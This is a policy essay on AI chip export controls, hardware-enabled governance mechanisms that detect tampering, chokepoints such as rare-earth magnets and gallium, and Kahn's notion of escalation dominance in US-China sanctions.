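# Weaponized interdependence and escalation dominance in chip sanctions

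## Governed chips, tampering and the threat of punishment

Weaponized interdependence is the use of control over a hub in an economic network to watch other states or cut them off. The advanced chips that train and run AI models have become one of its main instruments. The United States decides which foreign firms may buy the best of these chips. China, the main target of those decisions, controls supplies that American industry needs, including most of the world's rare-earth magnets, the strong permanent magnets used in motors, vehicles and weapons. Such supplies can be chokepoints, meaning they are so concentrated and so hard to replace that the state controlling them can impose large losses on others while losing little itself. When both sides control a chokepoint, each can answer a cut-off with one of its own. It is then unclear whether either side has escalation dominance, meaning that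 it would fare better than the other at every higher level of escalation the other could choose, and both sides know it.

One AI governance proposal would build functions into AI chips that report or limit what their owners do with them. Its advocates expect other states to punish a state that tampers with those functions.

In a hypothetical case, country A sells country B 100,000 such chips for its data centres, on condition that the built-in functions stay intact. Inspectors from A check a hundred chips at random and find broken seals on four, and a fuller search finds some 4,000. B's government blames a careless maintenance contractor. A had announced beforehand that it would stop selling chips to any state it caught tampering. But B supplies most of A's magnets, and a week after the inspection its trade ministry opens a "review" of magnet exports. A now has to decide whether to carry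 out its threat. B had to guess what A would decide before anyone broke a seal, and if it guessed that A would hold back, the threat did not deter tampering.

### What a governed chip can do

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in functions that report or limit how or where its owner uses it. In *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an ambitious version in which a small guarantee processor works alongside the AI chip in a secure enclosure and provides assurance about what the AI chip has done or will do.

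The simplest function is to report location. The chip exchanges messages with a server at a known position, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, or about 200 if the signal travels through glass fibre, where light is about a third slower. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, based its own location check on such delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

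A governed chip could also attest to its workload. The guarantee processor would issue a statement of, for instance, how much computing power a training run used or which safety tests the developer ran, and an outsider could verify it without seeing the model. The most intrusive function is the operating licence, a cryptographic permission that must be renewed at intervals to keep the chip running. The issuer can stop the chip by declining to renew the licence, so the licence could serve as a punishment as well as a safeguard.

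Location reports and workload statements can only verify compliance. Aarne and Petrie point out that verification cannot physically prevent a violation or force an owner to go on verifying. An owner can stop providing reports without tampering with the chip, and then the only remedy lies outside the chip. If the chip itself enforces a rule, by not running unless it has a licence or by blocking a forbidden kind of computation, the owner has to tamper with it to escape the rule.

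### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Tampering means altering a governed chip so that its reporting or limiting functions no longer work as intended. On a tamper-proof chip, this would be impossible, or the attempt would permanently disable the device. Someone with time and tools may succeed in altering a tamper-evident chip, but the attempt leaves traces that an inspector can find. Finding those traces does not by itself make a state safer, because it cannot simply discard another state's chip the way a customer throws away a medicine bottle with a broken seal.

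Tamper-evidence is the realistic standard at first when a state owns the chips, because a state has unrestricted access to them, has its own laboratories and faces no police enforcement. Aarne and Petrie accept that no secure enclosure could initially count as perfectly tamper-proof against such an owner, so they want a registry of who holds which chip and random inspections for signs of tampering. They say states might one day manage without the registry if devices were perfectly tamper-proof, a mechanism could always block forbidden uses (so that nobody had to rely on punishment), and misuse of ungoverned chips were not a concern. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first come to rely on the technology.

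Inspectors are more likely to detect tampering when more chips have been altered. If they examine a share *p* of all chips at random, and *n* chips bear traces of tampering, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testers who examine one in a thousand new devices leaving the factory have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. At the same rate, the inspectors in the imagined case had a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 4,000 altered chips. If B had altered only ten chips, the chance would have been 1 per cent.

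Ten altered chips may be enough to break some rules. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state would need many altered chips to evade rules on developing AI models, but only a few to break rules on deploying or adapting an existing one. They add that a single chip might be enough to get a powerful model out of the governed system. Random inspection is therefore a good check on large-scale cheating but a poor one on small-scale cheating. Even the favourable figure for large-scale cheating assumes that inspectors recognise every trace of tampering they examine.

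### Why detection needs punishment

Suppose tampering is worth *G* to B. A detects it with probability *d*, then carries out its threat with probability *q*, and the punishment costs B an amount *L*. On this simple reckoning tampering does not pay if

*d* × *q* × *L* > *G*.

Better seals and more inspectors raise *d*, the chance of discovery, but don't change the other terms. In the imagined case *d* is 0.98. If B would lose five times as much from the punishment as it gains from the tampering, it will refrain only if it thinks *q*, the chance of punishment after discovery, is better than about one in five. If B thinks *q* is zero, even the most skilful inspection won't deter it. The magnets lower *q* because they give A a reason to find the contractor story plausible. Whether B should expect A to punish it anyway depends on whether A's threat is credible, meaning that carrying it out would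 be in A's interest when the time came.

Detection without punishment still has some value, because A learns that the limits on B's computing no longer hold and can warn its allies or speed up its own work. But these steps protect A only after B has tampered with the chips, and B may well have taken them into account when it decided to tamper.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their scheme relies on the threat of punishment. Their discussion of defending the chips focuses mostly on detection, because they assume that "detectable attacks can then be deterred through various forms of retaliation". They list ending chip sales to the offending company or country, other sanctions, and other kinds of pressure. The assumption is reasonable when the offender is a small cloud company, or a state that needs chips and has nothing to withhold. It is much less clearly reasonable when the offender has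 counter-leverage, the ability to impose losses in return through chokepoints it controls. Aarne and Petrie also concede that the actors most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to international pressure and sanctions.

To retaliate, a state must also know whom to punish. The registry shows who owned a chip with a broken seal, but not who broke the seal or on whose orders. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie point out that a state might move some of its chips into a secret data centre and plausibly claim they had gone missing, as long as chips sometimes go missing for innocent reasons. They note that this excuse would be weaker if fewer chips were lost innocently. The equivalent for broken seals would be strict rules on who may open a machine and a record of each repair, so that B could not blame its contractor afterwards.

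### Policing a buyer and policing an equal

A case like the broken seals can arise in two settings, and the retaliation assumption does not fare equally well in both.

When country A polices the chips it exports to country B, A's rules apply to chips in B, but nobody inspects A's data centres. B must accept these terms or go without the chips. Aarne and Petrie observe that mechanisms for enforcing one country's export controls can work without international confidence in them, although openness about what they do would help trade. A's natural punishment is to stop selling, and its force depends on how much B needs the next shipment.

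When two powers police each other under an agreement, both accept limits and inspect each other's compliance, and each must be sure that the other has hidden nothing in the device. For states that cannot settle on a common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, so that the device locks if their outputs disagree. Stopping chip sales is a weaker punishment in this case, since a power that can bargain as an equal may well make its own chips and could gradually leave the agreement by producing ungoverned ones again. If a state broke an agreement that rests on verification, Aarne and Petrie expect the other states to retaliate largely in kind. Those states would probably stop verifying and complying too, which would make the world more dangerous for everyone, including them, even if no one restricted magnet exports.

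The United States and China have no agreement of the second kind. In the AI chip trade, the United States is the exporter and China is a buyer that can retaliate.

### Export controls and the law in December 2026

The exporter's ordinary tools are export controls, which take three main forms in American practice. Under a licence requirement, a company must get the government's permission before shipping a listed product to certain countries. An end-use rule forbids a sale, even of a product that would otherwise need no licence, when the seller knows or should know that the buyer intends a prohibited use such as weapons development. A blacklist names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without special permission, and the best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from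 autumn 2026. Licensing records showed that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. On 16 November it issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and on 23 November it blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre firm suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed had denied any wrongdoing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

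These tools rely on paperwork and border checks, which reveal little about where a chip is a year after delivery. Aarne and Petrie judge that the American rules of October 2023 closed the legal ways around the controls, and that widespread smuggling took their place. Smuggling drove Congress towards location checks. The Chip Security Act, which would require them, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By July the Act was on course to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an item from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final defence package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on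 Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December it was not yet law, and negotiators had not released the final wording.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered his version of the bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. Software that checks a chip's location would qualify, but so would periodic on-site audits, so a chip could satisfy the rule without being a governed chip. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or hardware changes, and it lets the department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness. It also exempts chips inside the United States, so it fits the case of an exporter policing a buyer.

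The text deals with tampering mainly through reporting and study. The department's final rule "may include" a duty to tell its export-control bureau when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of actual or attempted tampering. Within two years, the department must assess how vulnerable the mechanisms are to tampering and what tampering at scale would cost. Huizenga treats any breach of the section as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute under which American authorities fine and prosecute companies and individuals. It names no penalty for a state. If a foreign government ordered the tampering, the law would help Washington find out, but whoever was in office would decide how to respond.

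Chip makers have moved ahead of the law, though not on this point. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Enrolment had been voluntary, except for Southeast Asian firms that wanted Nvidia's official partner status. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, and the new requirement obliges its users to supply location data for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that on the two newest generations of chip, the software also confirms cryptographically that the components are genuine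 and their configuration intact. This is an early form of tamper-evidence, but it does not show what the chip has been computing.

Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company also plans physical inspections after delivery but has disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reported that the software cannot switch a chip off, a limit Nvidia chose to quiet fears of a hidden back door. These fears matter commercially because China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, a charge that Nvidia denies. The limit helps reassure buyers, but it also means that the exporter can only punish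 them by means outside the chip.

No rule in force or pending in Washington in early December 2026 appears to penalise tampering by a state. No government appears to have punished another for it either, so any judgement of how well such a threat would work has to rest on theory and on sanctions imposed for other reasons. The punishment Aarne and Petrie name first, a stop to further chip sales, also depends on there being sales to stop. By then Nvidia had halted its licensed sales to China of the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to ship there. It still sold less advanced chips in the region, worth $2.4 billion in the three months to October by Eastland's account, but another bill in the same defence package would bar the better ones for at least 18 months, whether or not anyone in China had tampered with a chip.

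## What makes a supply a chokepoint: chips, minerals, magnets and legacy chips compared

Cutting off chip sales punishes a state only if it needs the chips and can't get them elsewhere. The same is true of the magnets that state might withhold in reply. Most trade gives the seller no such leverage, because the buyer can pay a little more to another supplier. Since the 1940s, economists and political scientists have tried to work out which kinds of trade do, and their answers provide criteria for comparing American and Chinese supplies item by item.

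### From dependence to hubs

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, recall his central argument that trade can benefit both partners unequally, and that the inequality is a source of power. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, which gets only 2 per cent of its imports from there. Both gain from the trade, but if it stops, the small country has a crisis and the large one has a few shortages, so the large one can ask for favours in return for letting it continue. Hirschman advised small countries not to let any great power take too large a share of their trade. He also devised an index of trade concentration, which competition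 authorities now apply to companies.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a foreign supplier if a cut-off would hurt it before its government had changed any policy. It is vulnerable if the cut-off would still hurt after the government had done what it could, for instance by releasing stocks or paying for new factories. The United States was highly sensitive but hardly vulnerable to the loss of Chinese medical masks in 2020, an episode that Fishman (2026) describes for a different purpose in *How to Fight an Economic War*. The country imported about three-quarters of its masks from China when the pandemic began, and American shops ran out when Beijing kept Chinese masks at home. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks.

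Both accounts deal mainly with pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Farrell and Newman, instead examines the shape of whole networks, made up of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. They argue that the networks businesses build tend to develop hubs, which are nodes with far more ties than the rest. Newcomers are more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, and some services become more useful as more people use them. Routing traffic through a centre is also cheaper than linking everyone to everyone, and firms at the centre learn from all their dealings, which makes others more eager to deal with them. Once a hub exists, a rival must offer something better and also persuade many users to move at the same time.

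SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, grew this way. A group of European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by one New York bank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Nobody had planned it as a tool of foreign policy, but governments found they could use it as one.

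Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use such a hub. The first is the panopticon effect, in which a state with access to the hub can observe what passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. The second is the chokepoint effect, in which the state shuts others out of the hub and so out of most of the network.

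To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the hub orders. States that share jurisdiction have to act together. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT and the internet to show that the two conditions are separate. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, so the United States needs its European allies' agreement to have a country's banks expelled, but with that agreement it can use both effects. Much of the internet's traffic and many of its largest companies fall under American jurisdiction alone, so Washington can gather information without anyone else's agreement, but it has no domestic institutions for cutting another country off.

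The governed chips described in the previous section would give an exporter both a panopticon and a chokepoint. Location reports and workload statements would let the exporter monitor the chips inside the buyer's own data centre, and it could also refuse further sales. Using the chokepoint can weaken the panopticon, because a buyer that the exporter has cut off has little reason to keep sending reports.

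Magnets and minerals fit the theory less neatly. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Refined rare earths have very few suppliers outside China, but nobody gains from buying the same magnets as everyone else, so network effects don't explain the concentration. Costs explain much of it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises energy-importing countries, reports in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook* (2026) that building a mineral refinery outside the dominant supplier's country costs between 20 and more than 150 per cent more, and running one costs about 50 per cent more. Geology explains rather little. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on the concentration of AI's inputs, points out that gallium has no deposits of its own but occurs in traces in aluminium ores,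 and that one country's dominance lies in extracting it. A hub built on cheap processing probably cannot spread as far as one built on network effects, but the distinction makes no practical difference to a buyer who needs gallium next month.

### Three tests for a chokepoint

Fishman, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' centre for geoeconomics, sets three tests for a chokepoint. One country, or a coalition of close allies, must hold a dominant share of the market. Buyers must have no short-term substitute. And the controlling side must be able to do the target great harm while suffering little itself.

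Leading a market is not enough to meet the first test. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 per cent of the world's imports. President Trump expected other countries to give way to his tariffs because of this rank. Brazil and China both sold less to the United States in 2025 and still exported more in total than ever before. By contrast, one side controls about 90 per cent of the supplies that Washington and Beijing use most often as weapons, and the target must make do with the rest.

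The masks met the first test but failed the second, because they are simple products that need little capital to make. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production.

Fishman uses Canada as an example of a failure to meet the third condition. Canada sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and its pipelines run south, so it could not quickly sell elsewhere. But American refineries and power grids also rely on Canadian supplies, and one economist estimated that a 25 per cent tariff would cost American households about $700 each. The United States exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 its effective tariff on Canada was 3.1 per cent, the lowest among its major trading partners.

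Fishman thinks rare earths pass this test easily. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of neodymium, the main rare earth in strong magnets, would reduce the country's GDP by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. Unlike the export figure, the GDP loss comes from a model, and any such estimate depends heavily on how long the shortage lasts and how well manufacturers cope. Even if the true damage were a tenth as large, it would be nearly 20 times China's yearly earnings from the trade.

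The third test counts what a state loses by giving up its own sales but omits what it loses when the target retaliates, a gap that matters more when both sides have chokepoints. *International Power*, a 2025 working paper on trade and coercion, includes this second loss. It measures a state's leverage by how much the target imports from it, with more weight on goods that are hard to replace. Because the target can threaten to retaliate, what matters is the difference between the two sides' leverage. A supply can therefore pass all of Fishman's tests even if withholding it from a country with chokepoints of its own would bring large losses.

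### Why a cheap input can carry great power

Rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the car's cost by just 0.1 per cent. A state can still coerce a car industry by withholding them, because this cuts off the supply instead of raising the price. The damage then depends mostly on how well other things can replace the missing input.

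Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity model. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a firm changes the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A high σ means that the firm switches easily. If *p* is the price of each input and *a* a weight for its usefulness, the lowest cost of making one unit is

*c* = (Σ *a* *p*^(1 − σ))^(1/(1 − σ)).

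Each input contributes one term to the sum, and the term's share of the sum equals the input's share of total costs. When the firm loses an input with cost share *s*, the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of what it was. If σ is above 1, costs are therefore multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

Losing an input that accounts for 1 per cent of a firm's costs raises those costs by 0.3 per cent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 4, an increase few customers would notice. Costs rise by 5.2 per cent if σ is 1.2, and by 22 per cent if it is 1.05. The increase grows without limit as σ approaches 1, and at 1 or below the firm cannot produce anything without the input, however much it is willing to pay for other inputs.

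Rare earths in cars show why the last case matters. If tripling their price adds only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, they must account for about 0.05 per cent of that cost. Even with σ at 1.2, losing them completely would then raise costs by only a quarter of 1 per cent, which is too little to close a factory. Yet when China restricted exports in April 2025, some car factories around the world cut production or shut temporarily, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). The elasticity must therefore have been close to zero over a few weeks, because nobody can redesign an electric motor or approve a new supplier that fast. Engineers can do both within a few years, so σ rises over time. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the short-run elasticity determines sensitivity and the long-run elasticity determines vulnerability.

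When an input has no substitute, the value at stake is that of the whole finished product. The IEA estimates that the wider rare-earth controls Beijing announced in October 2025 and later suspended could, if fully applied, put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. That figure includes everything that depends on the material. It is better read as a ceiling than a forecast, because some production would continue with stocks, recycled material or Chinese licences. Akimitsu concludes, as the formula suggests, that the danger of a chokepoint lies in losing the input altogether.

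### Measuring the power of a cut-off

The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have used the same mathematics to estimate how much power the United States and China hold over other countries. Their paper *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) defines a great power's hold over a country as the percentage of profits that the country's producers would lose without the inputs the great power controls. No government would give up more than this to keep its access, so the figure is also the most the great power can demand.

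The estimate needs little data: how much a country spends on each sector, how much of that goes abroad, how much of the foreign part the great power controls, and the elasticities. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Clayton and colleagues used a simpler approximation. They multiplied the share of spending that goes to an industry by the fraction supplied by the great power, then by 1/(σ − 1) and by a factor for returns to scale. With the value they chose in 2026, that factor is 4, so a 1 per cent increase in costs reduces profits by roughly 4 per cent.

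Using trade figures for 2019, they found that American power rests largely on financial services and Chinese power almost entirely on manufactured goods. The contrast partly reflects the elasticities they used. They set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance, because a bank that loses access to the dollar system has few alternatives. The ranking depends on the elasticity, which they call notoriously difficult to estimate.

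Power also rises faster than market share. If a country loses a share ω of its basket of foreign suppliers, the basket's price is multiplied by (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)). With σ set to the elasticity for goods, a great power that controls 85 per cent of the basket can raise its price by 46 per cent, and one that controls 95 per cent can raise it by 82 per cent. With the elasticity for finance, the price is multiplied by 11 at 85 per cent control and by 47 at 95 per cent. A rival supplier that grows from 1 to 10 per cent of a market therefore reduces the dominant state's power more than any later growth of the same size. For this reason, Clayton and colleagues distinguish sharply in *Understanding Geoeconomics* between 95 per cent control, where a target must accept almost any terms, and 85 per cent, where it has real alternatives.

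These estimates have some serious gaps when applied to the contest over chips and magnets. They assume that firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, so they leave out the first weeks of a shortage. They also treat all goods as one sector, and the economists note that such broad categories may hide China's hold on rare earths. In the model, only the great power makes threats, and nobody retaliates. A separate paper, *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), models two great powers that trade with each other, but it focuses mainly on their competition for power over third countries.

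Real threats are also hard to observe, because the most powerful ones work without being carried out. Clayton and colleagues therefore used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure. They found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by spending more on domestic research, while Western firms mostly said they had complied with American demands to sell less to China.

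A state that controls several supplies can threaten to withhold all of them together. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, see this ability to coordinate threats across relationships as the source of geoeconomic power. China could stop supplying gallium and magnets at the same time, and the United States could likewise cut off access to both chips and the dollar.

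### American supplies: AI chips, design software and lithography

Fishman puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips above 85 per cent and counts this as an effective monopoly. Clayton and colleagues expect leverage to fade at that same level. But neither judgement should rest on Nvidia's share alone, because leverage depends on how much of the market a country controls. Some of Nvidia's competitors, such as AMD, are also American, so Washington controls more of the market than Nvidia does. Leverage also depends on how many chips Chinese buyers can get from Huawei and other Chinese designers, and how good those chips are. They have lagged behind Nvidia's best. How quickly they are catching up is disputed, and much of the argument about escalation dominance depends on the answer.

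The earlier stages of chip production are even more concentrated. Akimitsu compares them using Hirschman's index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a supplier with 90 per cent of the market contributes 8,100. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The lithography machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all. Advanced packaging, which joins an AI chip to its memory, scores 8,100. The fast memory comes from three firms and scores 4,174. By comparison, the use of leading AI models scores only about 1,150.

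A high score shows that someone has a chokepoint, but Washington does not necessarily control it. ASML, the lithography company, is Dutch. TSMC, the leading packaging company and the manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, is Taiwanese. Two of the three memory makers are South Korean. Measured against Farrell and Newman's first condition, the United States has direct jurisdiction over the design and sale of AI chips but only indirect influence over the equipment and factories behind them. It has responded by persuading allied governments to adopt similar controls and by claiming authority over foreign products that contain American technology or were made with it.

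Clayton and colleagues estimate American power twice, once for the United States alone and once for a coalition that includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The coalition is much more powerful, but it also gives the target more governments to pressure. The Netherlands and South Korea have industries that need magnets, and either might hesitate to join a punishment it had no part in threatening.

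The United States depends less on allies to control design software, which engineers need to lay out billions of transistors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the field along with a business that Germany's Siemens owns but runs largely from the United States. Chinese suppliers exist, but chip designers cannot easily change tools mid-project, and the most advanced factories support only a few tools.

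The cost to the user is moderate. Eastland reported that Nvidia's remaining sales in the region were $2.4 billion a quarter. At that rate, a complete stop would cost the company $9.6 billion in sales a year, nearly three times what China earned from all its rare-earth exports in 2024. A company of Nvidia's size can tolerate that loss, so the chip controls pass the third test as long as China does not retaliate.

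### Chinese supplies: rare earths, minor metals and legacy chips

China's share of rare-earth production grows at each stage. Miners extract the ore, refiners separate the mixed elements into oxides, and other producers turn the oxides into metals, alloys and finally magnets. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of magnet rare earths and refined 91 per cent, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. It makes almost 95 per cent of permanent magnets, up from about half two decades ago, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

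On the arithmetic above, a 60 per cent share of mining alone would give China only modest power. The chokepoint comes from the later stages, refining and magnet-making. A new mine in Australia or California does little for a motor manufacturer if the ore still has to be refined in China or the metal made into magnets there. China's share of refining has begun to fall slightly, but *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (Bank of Finland, BOFIT, 2026) describes the new capacity elsewhere as relatively small.

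China also meets Farrell and Newman's two conditions more simply than the United States does. The refineries and magnet factories are on its own territory, so it needs no ally's consent. Its export-control institutions came later but have grown fast. The IEA counts three times as many mineral tariff codes under Chinese export control as in 2023. Export licensing can also create a small panopticon effect, since a government that asks who will use each shipment learns which foreign factories depend on those supplies.

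China's hold on the minor metals varies. It leads in refining 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks, with an average share of about 70 per cent, as Electric Energy Online reported. That average falls short of a monopoly. Gallium, used in radar, fast chargers and some chips, is well above it. Akimitsu gives gallium a score of nearly 9,800, which implies that one country makes about 99 per cent of the supply. Germanium, used in fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses, appears with gallium on the IEA's list of the materials most exposed to disruption. Antimony, used in flame retardants and ammunition, is not on that list, although the agency describes a secure supply of it as increasingly important. China shares the antimony market with several other producers, including Tajikistan and Russia.

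Prices provide some evidence of how much the controls restrict supply. The IEA found that gallium and the two rare earths that keep magnets strong at high temperatures, dysprosium and terbium, cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Germanium cost almost three times as much. Gaps that wide would close within weeks if buyers had another source or could do without. They also show that some material still reaches buyers willing to pay, so they don't measure the effect of a complete cut-off.

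Legacy chips are the weakest case as a category. They are made with older processes and go into cars, appliances and weapons. China is a large and growing producer, but so are Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea, so no country has a chokepoint on the first test. Particular parts can still be hard to replace, because a car maker approves a specific chip from a specific factory, and approving a replacement can take months even if the chip costs a few cents. The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, showed that Beijing could disrupt foreign car production by holding back finished chips from one company's Chinese plant. This leverage is real but uneven, because it depends on which parts a buyer happened to choose, and the state using it may not know beforehand where it will do damage.

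The table compares the supplies. The verdicts in its last column are based on Fishman's tests and the evidence above, and do not account for retaliation.

| Supply | Concentration | Who can cut it off | Installed or used up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia above 85% (Fishman) | United States; production depends on Taiwan and South Korea | Installed in data centres | Chokepoint, weaker where Chinese chips will do |
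| Advanced lithography | One company; index of 10,000 (Akimitsu) | Netherlands, under American pressure | Installed, but needs parts and service | Strong chokepoint that depends on an ally |
| Design software | Three main firms | Mostly the United States | Installed, under licences that expire | Probable chokepoint |
| Rare-earth refining | China 91% in 2024 (IEA) | China alone | Used up in production | Strong chokepoint |
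| Rare-earth magnets | China almost 95% (IEA) | China alone | Used up in production | Strong chokepoint |
| Gallium | About 99%, from an index near 9,800 (Akimitsu) | China alone | Used up in production | Strong chokepoint |
| Germanium | Among the most exposed materials (IEA) | China, for much of the supply | Used up in production | Probable chokepoint |
| Antimony | Several producing countries | China, in part | Used up in production | Doubtful |
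| Legacy chips | Many producers in several countries | China, for particular parts | Used up in production | Only for particular parts |

### Installed chips and consumed magnets

A cut-off of magnets takes effect sooner than a cut-off of AI chips. An AI chip in a data centre keeps working after its maker stops selling to the owner. The owner loses future shipments, which it needs to expand and to replace old equipment, so the harm is small at first and grows. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that AI chips lose their value quickly as more efficient generations appear.

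Suppose country B has a million chips, retires 15 per cent of them each year, and had planned to expand its stock by 40 per cent a year. If a cut-off leaves it unable to buy any more chips, its engineers would notice nothing in the first month. After one year it would have 850,000 chips, about three-fifths of what it had planned. After three years it would have about 614,000, compared with the more than 2.7 million it had planned.

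A factory that builds motors stops when it runs out of magnets. If it holds enough for *w* weeks and loses a fraction *f* of its supply, the stock lasts *w*/*f* weeks. Eight weeks' stock therefore lasts eight weeks in a complete cut-off and almost 27 weeks if supply falls by 30 per cent. Manufacturers who order parts just in time hold much less than eight weeks' stock. Fishman recounts that within weeks of China's restrictions in April 2025, Ford had to close a plant that makes the Explorer because it was short of magnets.

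Buyers can lengthen *w* in advance. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could hold stockpiles of 11 high-risk materials for a combined net cost of less than $900 million a year, which is very little compared with the value of the production at stake. A stockpile can turn a crisis of weeks into one of months, long enough for the exporter's own losses to matter and for substitutes to appear, though it does not remove the chokepoint. Until such stocks exist, timing favours China in a short contest, because the American side would have to go without magnets for a long time before the loss of AI chips hurt China as much.

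Cutting off chips can hurt a company quickly if it builds them into its products, because it uses them up just as a motor manufacturer uses up magnets. Magnets already in a car, like chips already installed, go on working. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts in 2018, including Qualcomm's chips, ZTE announced within weeks that its main operations had ceased. It needed new chips for every phone and every piece of network equipment it sold. ZTE survived because Xi Jinping asked Trump for a reprieve. China can put equally quick pressure on foreign car makers by withholding legacy chips. Restrictions on lithography machines and design software fall between the fast and slow cases, since a factory that already has them still needs spare parts, servicing and licence renewals.

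An operating licence would also make a cut-off of AI chips take effect faster. If each licence lasted 30 days, the exporter could stop an entire data centre within a month without waiting for the hardware to age. A chip cut-off could then be as quick as a magnet cut-off, but a state that feared one would have good reason not to buy the chips.

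## What escalation dominance requires

If a state stops selling chips and its rival responds by withholding magnets, the state could then ban sales of chip-making equipment too, and the rival could also withhold gallium. Strategists call such a series of increasingly severe measures an escalation ladder, and each measure a rung. Before a government takes the first measure, it has to consider how it would fare several rungs higher, because the other side may escalate that far.

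### Kahn's definition

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, introduced the term "escalation dominance" in *On Escalation* (1965). His escalation ladder had 44 rungs, from manoeuvres short of a crisis to all-out nuclear war. In extracts published by the Hudson Institute, he describes the ladder as a convenient list of a strategist's options and says that no path up it is inevitable. The rungs listed in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* also include economic pressure, in the form of a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade.

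Kahn defined escalation dominance as "a capacity, other things being equal," that lets its holder "enjoy marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder" (quoted in Miles, 2018, *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*). Under this definition, a side could dominate one part of the ladder but not the next, and a marked advantage need not mean victory. Kahn's last book, published posthumously in 1984, set a stricter standard. For the United States to dominate the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders would have to "always consider conciliation to be preferable to continued conflict and escalation".

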